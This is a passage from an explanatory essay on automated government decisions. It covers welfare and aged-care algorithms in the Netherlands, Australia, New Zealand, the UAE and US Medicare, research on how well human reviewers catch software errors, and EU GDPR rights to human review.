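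Algorithmic racism, which people often blame for this case, explains only part of the harm. The model helped determine which parents came under scrutiny, and it made non-Dutch applicants more likely to be selected. Choosing parents by lottery would have spread the harm more fairly, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families. Officials investigating organised fraud also used nationality without any help from the model. Having a person review every flagged file did not protect the parents, because the reviewer applied the same all-or-nothing rule.

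### An assessor who cannot disagree

Australia's current dispute concerns Support at Home, a programme that has funded care for older people in their own homes since November 2025. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that the comparison with Robodebt is inexact because a human assessor still meets each applicant. The assessor asks about the person's health, memory and daily life, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another assigns a priority in the queue. Both apply fixed rules, and the health department stresses that the tool is not AI.

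The eight funding levels are worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire* puts the difference between neighbouring levels at A$5,300 to A$20,000. It also describes a weakness in the design, which relies on experts' estimates of how much support a person with particular answers would need. The developers could have followed a large number of older people to see what care they needed and how well it worked, but there is no public evidence that anybody did.

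The tool also combines 11 questionnaires, each with its own errors. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only 57% of assessments (0.95^11). Many of those errors would be too small to move anyone to another level, so fewer than 43% of people would get the wrong funding. Treating the result as final is still risky.

The government deliberately removed the assessor's power to override the result, so that people with the same answers would get the same funding. She is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test, because nothing happens without her interview, but she cannot correct a level she thinks is plainly wrong. She still helps write the support plan and can approve some services, within the limits the algorithm has set.

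The department has blamed wrong results on the assessors, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some assessors may enter poor data. But the arrangement also tempts a conscientious assessor to make a frail man's answers sound worse if she believes he needs more help than the tool will give him, because she has no other way to get it.

A Senate inquiry heard in 2026 that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. That is a small number compared with the roughly 200,000 assessments completed in 2024-25, before the programme began, but it is a poor guide to the error rate. Applicants often don't know how the tool reached their level, and many are ill, so errors may go unchallenged. People can also request a review when the tool was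 right. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers benefit financially from higher funding, but they also see the clients every week.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and might still not understand the legal framework it had created. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms.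 The other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the Ombudsman's report, but he could not yet tell whether outside experts could reproduce the algorithm's results.

The investigation did not test whether the funding levels were clinically right or count how often they were wrong. The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that those trials involved earlier versions. So nobody has yet shown publicly whether the algorithm is accurate overall.

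The main remedy is also unfinished. The Greens, the conservative Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to restore the human override, which passed the Senate by mid-2026. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the governing Labor party voted against the bill but promised its own mechanism. The bill then stalled before the House of Representatives. In November a Senate committee was still urging the government to change the law, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government instead plans a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

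The algorithm is also getting some of the blame for a shortage of care. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the system had already approved for them. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A better algorithm might move her up the queue, but someone else would then wait longer unless the government and care providers supplied more care.

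### Why automate at all?

Human officials are less consistent than most people imagine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag compared American asylum decisions and found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges may have seen somewhat different cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A person whose life depends on such a decision might reasonably prefer that it be made by a rule.

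Consistency can be compatible with getting everybody wrong, however. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), use a standard formula to separate two components of error:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors scatter around that average. Suppose a group of older Australians all need level 5. If human assessors give half of them level 4 and half level 6, the bias is 0, the noise is 1 and the total is 1. If an algorithm gives all of them level 4, the bias is −1, the noise is 0 and the total is also 1. The two are equally bad on this measure, but a second opinion could help someone whom an assessor underrated, whereas running the algorithm again would give her the same answer. The algorithm also costs the government less, so officials may be slow to look for the problem.

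An algorithm with little bias would be better than both. Errors that are the same in every case are also easier to repair once somebody admits to them. After conceding in court, the Australian government could identify the debts based on income averaging and refund them in bulk. If hundreds of caseworkers had each misjudged people's income in their own way, somebody would have had to reopen the files one at a time.

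Software can also reduce petty corruption by removing the official who wants a cut. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced biometric smartcards for collecting public wages and pensions, in a random order across areas with about 19 million inhabitants. In the wage programme, people got their money sooner, and the amount that went missing on the way fell by about 40%. This is unusually strong evidence, but it covers only verifying people's identity and paying them, because the cards did not decide who qualified.

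The same researchers found much worse results in the state of Jharkhand, which had begun to require fingerprint checks for subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020) reports that the checks did not by themselves reduce theft, and that people who had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. Andhra Pradesh had kept manual payments available for people without cards, which probably explains part of the difference.

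Ministers most often argue for automated decisions on the grounds of speed. A claimant who needs rent money on Friday gains a lot from a program that approves her claim on Tuesday, and a wrong approval usually does her less harm than a wrong refusal. This suggests a compromise of letting software grant claims but allowing only a person to refuse them. That protects applicants well, but it costs the government money whenever the software approves claims it shouldn't, and it leaves staff with many difficult cases.

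### How far governments intend to go

New Zealand has chosen a broad power to automate benefit decisions, which the government promises to use sparingly. On 29 May 2026 the government announced that the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill had passed its third reading. The Green Party's *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026) dates the first reading to the same day, which suggests that Parliament rushed the bill through all its stages at once. According to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the ministry will automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion, and the law contains requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight. The Greens object that the bill allows automation of any benefit decision. Both descriptions can be true, because the government's plan to automate only straightforward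 decisions does not bind a later minister.

Apart from the heating money, some payments did wrongly stop in New Zealand this year because staff could not keep up with the paperwork from the new annual reviews. The government had expected automation to take over parts of those reviews. More software, or fewer compulsory reviews, might have prevented the harm, which complicates the usual argument.

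Australia has gone further in legislation. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with serious disabilities, and a 2026 bill set out to let computers make "evaluative determinations" under the scheme. The explanatory memorandum defines these as decisions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Most governments say they will not automate such decisions. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that people would find an automated NDIS decision harder to challenge. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger 2026) reports that the bill passed in August amid official denials about automation, and that the government is also preparing a general framework for automated decisions.

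The agency that runs the scheme had promised in December 2025 that trained staff would always approve people's support plans. But Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS* also cites a Guardian report of an internal briefing, which suggested that staff would be unable to amend computer-generated plans. If the scheme works this way in practice, staff will be in much the same position as the aged-care assessor, with no option but to approve.

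The United Arab Emirates has announced the largest programme. In April 2026 its cabinet set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that agencies' performance will depend on "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". Managers judged this way have more reason to automate quickly than to report an agent's mistakes.

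Whether the UAE meets its 50% target also depends on what it counts. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of an Emirati finance company, said that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were still a long way off. An agent that renews a driving licence and one that decides whether a family may stay in the country could each count as one service, despite the big difference between them.

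So far the work has mostly been preparation. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a launch workshop for the strategy and policy part of the programme. Faisal (2026) reports in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that by late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud are among the 17 companies that have joined. Some recurring services, such as licence renewals in Ajman, one of the seven emirates, are beginning to work without a new request from the user each time.

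Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, used to rarely ask doctors to seek approval before treatment. Since January 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR has introduced such requests in six states for certain services, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor sends the patient's records to a private company, whose AI software compares them with Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay. Doctors can skip the request, but they then face a review after treatment and may not get paid.

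The services in the pilot cost Medicare $12.3 billion nationally in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds. The average cost of a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Innocent causes seem unlikely to explain all of that increase.

The way Medicare pays the companies is more worrying. They receive a percentage of the savings from refused claims, so the clinician who must sign each refusal works for a business that earns more when she refuses. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026) notes that the agency also promises to penalise the companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. The incentive to refuse would be a problem even without software, and critics add that a busy clinician will tend to defer to the software.

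The launch went badly. In the first three months, Medicare asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to fix problems, according to records cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who gets injections for back pain at a clinic two and a half hours from his home. When he arrived in February, he learned that he needed approval, so he went home and returned about a month later. Software failures have caused some of the pilot's delays, but Curry's wasted trip resulted from the new approval requirement and could have happened even if approvals were handled on paper.

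In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that Medicare should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The pilot continues for now, but Representative Suzan DelBene of Washington state has sponsored a bill to roll it back.

Neprash and Barnett published the first measurement of the pilot's effects in October 2026, comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that over the first six months, steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other services in the pilot by 19.5%. Because the other states don't require approval, the comparison measures the combined effect of the approval requirement and the AI. To isolate the AI's effect,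 Medicare would have to randomly assign some requests to human reviewers working without it. Neprash said the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Data on refusals alone won't answer that, because some doctors may have stopped requesting approval.

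## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Governments that automate a decision usually promise that a person will check it. Whether the check helps depends on how often the software is wrong and how well the reviewer can tell its mistakes from its correct outputs. Reviewers catch mistakes, but they also overrule the software when it is right, and they can add more errors than they fix.

### The arithmetic of review

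Consider a caseworker who reviews yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to suspend a payment. The software is wrong in a share *e* of cases. She corrects a share *d* of those errors, and she wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. (In the arithmetic of false alarms, *d* and *f* described the software. Here they describe the person checking it.) Review makes the decisions more accurate only if

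*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the share of all decisions that she repairs, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, and the caseworker corrects 40% of its errors but overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 decisions, the software makes 500 errors. She corrects 200 of them, which raises accuracy by 2 percentage points, but she also wrongly overrides 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions, which lowers it by 2.85 points. Overall, accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%.

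When software is right in 95% of cases, it produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer improves the results only if she is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. The threshold is 4 times if the software errs in 20% of cases and 99 times if it errs in 1%. A reviewer who improved last year's results may therefore worsen this year's if the software has become more accurate and her skills have stayed the same.

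Even without these numbers, a manager can tell whether review raises accuracy by checking whether more than half of the overrides are right, because in a yes-or-no decision every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. In the example, only 200 of the 485 overrides (41%) are right. An agency could estimate this share by asking a second team to decide a sample of overridden cases without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision.

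Some mistakes matter more than others. If all 10,000 outputs are proposed suspensions, the caseworker's correct overrides protect 200 people who are entitled to their money, and her mistaken ones let 285 people keep money they shouldn't have. Someone who thinks a wrongful suspension does twice as much harm as a wrongful payment should want this review, even though it lowers accuracy.

At three minutes each, the 10,000 reviews also take 500 hours, or two and a half hours for each error corrected.

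### Looking for something that is rarely there

In the model, *d* is fixed, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group found that people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. This means *f* falls along with *d*, so overall accuracy could rise or fall, but a larger share of the software's errors gets through.

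Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a related result from a later experiment, in which recruiters who worked with lower-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. It suggests that people practise checking when there are errors to find, though this is not a good reason to buy worse software.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how a language model had graded 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that some experiments found people relied more on automation under time pressure, while others found they relied on it less.

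### When the software gives wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make a person act on bad advice or overlook a problem the machine did not flag. The strictest way to measure it is to record reviewers' own judgements first, then show them wrong outputs and count how often they abandon a correct answer.

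Few experiments are that strict, but some have found large effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), which the EDPS cites as a warning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

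The best recent evidence about benefits comes from a Los Angeles study, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). It tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

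On the 35 questions where at least some participants saw a wrong chatbot suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right without a suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' perception of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

These results fit the model fairly well. The caseworkers reached the right answer in 18.5% of cases where the advice was wrong (*d*) and departed from the advice in 27% of cases where it was correct (*f*). At those rates, letting them overrule the chatbot would improve on its accuracy only if it was wrong on more than 59% of questions. With a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, caseworkers would get about 65% of these questions right. They managed only 38% alone, but would get 85% by copying every answer.

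The experiment probably makes reviewers look worse than they are. Most of the 35 questions were hard, the caseworkers' jobs covered a dozen or more benefit programmes, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. A caseworker with the policy manual open might well catch more errors, but she would need more than the 37 seconds these caseworkers typically spent on a question.

The same pattern appears across many other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly tested tools much weaker than today's.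 Newer medical trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

An agency can therefore describe the same tool as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. If no responsible agency would let the software decide alone, it makes sense to compare assisted caseworkers with unassisted ones. But an agency that already has accurate software and adds a reviewer to make it safer should compare the reviewed decisions with those the software makes alone.

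### Is it the machine, or just the advice?

A caseworker who follows an algorithm's bad advice might follow a colleague's just as readily, so this evidence doesn't prove that people trust machines too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands about teachers' contracts (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Some participants saw a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from a human expert. The participants, including 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

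The researchers also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, with 904 participants, whether the advice came from software or a person. A reviewer with this tendency might overrule a wrong fraud flag on a claimant who reminds her of her neighbours but let the same wrong flag stand for a recent immigrant, so her review would add bias even if the system had none.

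The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal.

It makes little difference to the claimant whether the caseworker trusts software in particular or advice in general, but it matters more to an agency choosing a remedy. If people follow any confident advice, teaching them to distrust computers will not help much.

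### Which errors people notice

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot.

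Errors in benefit decisions are often of this last kind, as when South Africa's bank check counted funeral contributions as income.

Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of extra work by requiring half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This group corrected fewer errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the finding as evidence of automation bias, which is fair. But the extra work did not reduce overall accuracy, because the group also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had said a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than enthusiasts did.

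### Reviewers who know something the software doesn't

The most encouraging field evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, and they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss some of the highest-risk cases. After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch to find out whether screeners had noticed the wrong scores.

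The screeners often caught scoring errors. They sent 66% of cases with a compulsory flag for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged because of the fault. They were better at spotting cases whose scores were too low. Among cases that showed a middling score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others.

A "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the working software would have produced, so it was not necessarily wrong about the child. The nine-point gap for mistaken compulsory flags is also modest. But these were trained staff making real decisions, and they had advantages over the caseworkers in Los Angeles. They had heard the call, they could look up the family's records, and they had learned to make the decision before the score existed, a skill newer staff may never acquire.

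In a later trial covering 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly gave child-protection workers access to an algorithm's score. Where workers could see the score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the score let them concentrate on information the algorithm did not have. Grimon and Mills also concluded that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, but that comparison relies on modelling because the algorithm never decided cases by itself.

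Judges who decide on bail also have information that the algorithm lacks, and most of them use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to dramatic ones.

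So extra information helps only reviewers who know how to use it. It may also matter that screeners quickly learn a lot from a phone call, while a bail judge has to predict how a stranger will behave over several months. An agency could let only staff whose past overrides have turned out well override decisions, although it would need many cases to tell skill from luck.

Staff opinion is a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues built a tool for Colorado's unemployment insurance office that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. All eight called it useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Senior staff who compared the drafts without knowing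 their origin saw no clear difference in quality.

The same senior staff did prefer the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the ones the office had originally sent, choosing the trial version in 56% of comparisons and the original in 26%. The adjudicators may have been unusually good, or may have tried harder because researchers were watching. But they also had no backlog and could see all the relevant records in one place, conditions an agency could arrange without buying AI.

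### Why Polish advisers almost never overrode

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on details such as age, education and work history. The profile determined what help they could get. An adviser could change it, but Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that advisers did so in only 0.58% of cases.

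Whatever the program's accuracy, the override rate means the advisers improved it by at most 0.58 percentage points, even if every change they made was right. If the program put 5% of people in the wrong profile, they corrected no more than one error in eight. Spanish police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, so they could have improved its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points.

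Psychology alone can't easily explain a rate this low. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental shortcuts and neglected their working conditions. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on frontline oversight.

In the EDPS's account of the same offices, the rules let advisers override the program but gave no clear guidance on when to do so. Advisers had too many clients, and some local managers discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared questions from higher authorities. Poor training left advisers with little professional basis for disagreeing with the program. The program also presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against the client in front of the adviser.

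Teaching these advisers about automation bias would have done little good, because an adviser whose manager forbids overrides has a *d* of zero, however good her judgment is. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the government decided to scrap the system after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog.

Employers can also influence reviewers without giving orders. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that safeguard. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first, even when nobody had stated them.

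### Which designs help

Explaining the software's output can make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment described by the EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment in which clinicians received biased AI advice. Pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not remove the harm.

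*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer takes much less effort than working it out alone. Telling Ruth's caseworker that "recent deposits" raised the risk score gives her a reason to agree. She would have something to look into if the system showed her the sentence in Ruth's letter that mentions a funeral.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool of the second kind. When a creditor sues and the other side never responds, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone should still check that the paperwork proves the debt. The tool cites the passages relevant to each legal requirement. In 204 paired comparisons, reviewers using it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster, though the time saving was not clear for two of the requirements.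 They accepted fewer bad claims without rejecting more good ones, so the tool seems to have raised *d* without raising *f*.

Confidence scores, which estimate how likely the software's output is to be right, help only if they are accurate. Outputs with a score of 90% should be right about nine times in ten. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that even accurate scores may not lead to more correct answers if the same questions are difficult for people and language models, because the caseworker then gets a warning but still doesn't know the answer.

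Another design makes the reviewer decide before she sees the output. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce overreliance. The design also gives the agency a useful record of what the reviewer thought before and after seeing the output. But she has to do the whole job herself, which removes most of the time saving. The order may also matter less than one would expect. In the 2026 medical trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second.

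Because real threats are rare, airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could similarly plant known errors in the review queue and make sure none reaches a claimant. This would keep reviewers alert and measure *d* directly. The agency would also have to include cases it knows to be correct, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. However, designers can only plant errors they have thought of. If officials had planted errors in South Africa's bank check, they might have included wrong sums, but probably not a funeral contribution.

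### Sending the right cases to a person

Instead of reviewing everything, an agency can send people only the cases in which the software is least certain. Suppose the 1,000 least certain of the 10,000 decisions contain half of all the errors. The same reviewer, with the same *d* of 40% and *f* of 3%, now improves accuracy:

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 1,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she sees | 500 | 250 |
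| Errors corrected | 200 | 100 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 285 | 23 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −85 | +77 |
| Hours, at 3 minutes a case | 500 | 50 |

She could also spend ten times as long on each case for the same cost, but nobody looks at the other 250 errors.

The scheme works only if the uncertain cases contain a lot of errors, which is hard to guarantee. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic, using eight reasonable setups of the same model. All eight were between 68% and 70% accurate. But a rule that sent every output with a certainty score below 0.99 to a person would have selected 0.9% of the outputs under one setup and 41% under another. In an office with 10,000 cases, a person would review 90 under the first setup and 4,100 under the second. The scores were not calibrated to show how likely an answer was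 to be right, so a different measure of certainty might work better.

Sending a case to a person only when several setups disagree misses cases where the setups agree with each other but not with people. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's setups gave the same answer and human coders had given a different one, so this rule would not have sent those questions to a reviewer.

Even when the right cases reach a human reviewer, showing her the software's answer can keep her from catching its errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them, so they were good cases to send to people. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but produced no reliable gain where it was wrong. When the model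 was wrong, people who saw its outputs adopted its answer more often than not. An agency that sends a case to a person because it distrusts the software's answer should probably hide that answer until she has decided.

It also makes sense to keep checking some of the cases that the AI doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-stamp cases, assuming that 80% of the AI's flags pointed to real errors. Checking only flagged cases brought 17 to 21 jurisdictions to a target error rate, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 25 to 27 jurisdictions. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the combination did better because people can find kinds of errors that the AI can't detect.

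### Why the clerk gets the blame

Suppose a caseworker reviews 300 proposals a day, 5% of which are wrong. If she catches 40% of the errors, nine wrong decisions a day go out with her approval, or almost 2,000 in a working year. Even if she somehow catches 80%, more than 600 a year still go out. When a newspaper finds one of them, the evidence, such as a funeral receipt, will be in the file, so the error will look obvious and nobody will consider how little time she had to check it.

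The reviewer didn't choose the software, its threshold or her daily quota, and she probably can't change any of them, but her name is on the decision. The people who chose them can truthfully say that a human checked every case.

Fear of blame also changes how the caseworker decides. If she overrides a proposed suspension and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, she alone is to blame, whereas she can share the blame for following a wrong proposal. The economist Alex Albright found evidence of this among American bail judges, some of whose cases came with an algorithm's recommendation and some without. When the algorithm recommended leniency, judges made 30% to 40% more lenient decisions in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, because she can share responsibility for it. Those recommendations favoured the defendant,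 but a system that recommends suspensions would make it safer for a nervous caseworker to suspend people.

The EDPS recommends that after a failure, investigators ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures gave the operator a fair chance to stop the failure, as well as why she didn't. This should not excuse a reviewer who had the time, the facts and the authority but didn't look. But an agency can tell her apart from an overloaded colleague only if it records how long each review took, what was on the screen and what happened to earlier overrides.

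### When review adds accuracy

A reviewer improves decisions when enough of the proposed decisions she sees are wrong and she can find information the software doesn't have. Ruth's caseworker could meet both conditions. Suppose the agency sends her only the proposed suspensions in which a balance rose above the limit and fell again within a month, and 40% of these are wrong. She phones each claimant and asks where the money came from. If this lets her correct 80% of the errors, but convincing lies lead her to reject 5% of the justified suspensions, then for every 100 cases she corrects 32 wrong decisions and reverses 3 right ones.

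She could be far less skilled than that and still do some good. If she overrode half of the wrong suspensions and a quarter of the justified ones, she would correct 20 errors and introduce 15. But if she reviewed the whole queue, where 5% of the proposals are wrong, then at the same rates she would correct 2.5 errors in every 100 proposals and introduce almost 24.

A reviewer's skill doesn't help if she lacks the power to act on what she learns. Australia's aged-care assessors can't change the funding level, so *d* and *f* are both zero for them.

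Agencies rarely publish *d* or *f*, even where the law requires them to provide oversight. Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, would require agencies to show that their reviewers can do the job before relying on them. For a simple test, an agency could give ordinary caseworkers a few hundred old cases for which it has since established the right answer, including many that the software got wrong. The caseworkers would use their usual screens and have their usual three minutes.

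## Legal rights to human review and how appeals work

The law may entitle a claimant to learn that software was involved in a decision, to get reasons, to reach a person and to appeal, though she can't make an agency test its reviewers. These rights depend on each other, because a claimant who doesn't know that a program made the decision won't know to ask for a human review, and an appeal is hard to write without knowing what went wrong. The best-known set of such rights is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018.

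### Notice and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan or a stopped benefit is significant enough, but an advertisement for shoes normally isn't. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects.

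An organisation may still automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give her side and contest the result. A government will usually rely on a law that authorises the decision. That law must contain safeguards, and the court listed the same three rights among them. Parliaments can therefore authorise automated benefit decisions under Article 22 as long as claimants can still reach a person.

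The duty to give notice depends on the same test. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". If a caseworker takes a real part in the decision, the organisation can avoid the prohibition, the special notice and the explanation. This gives it a reason to have someone approve decisions without reviewing them. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent that in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But a claimant can't see how long the caseworker looked at her file, so she may never find out that she had these rights.

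### When a credit score is the decision

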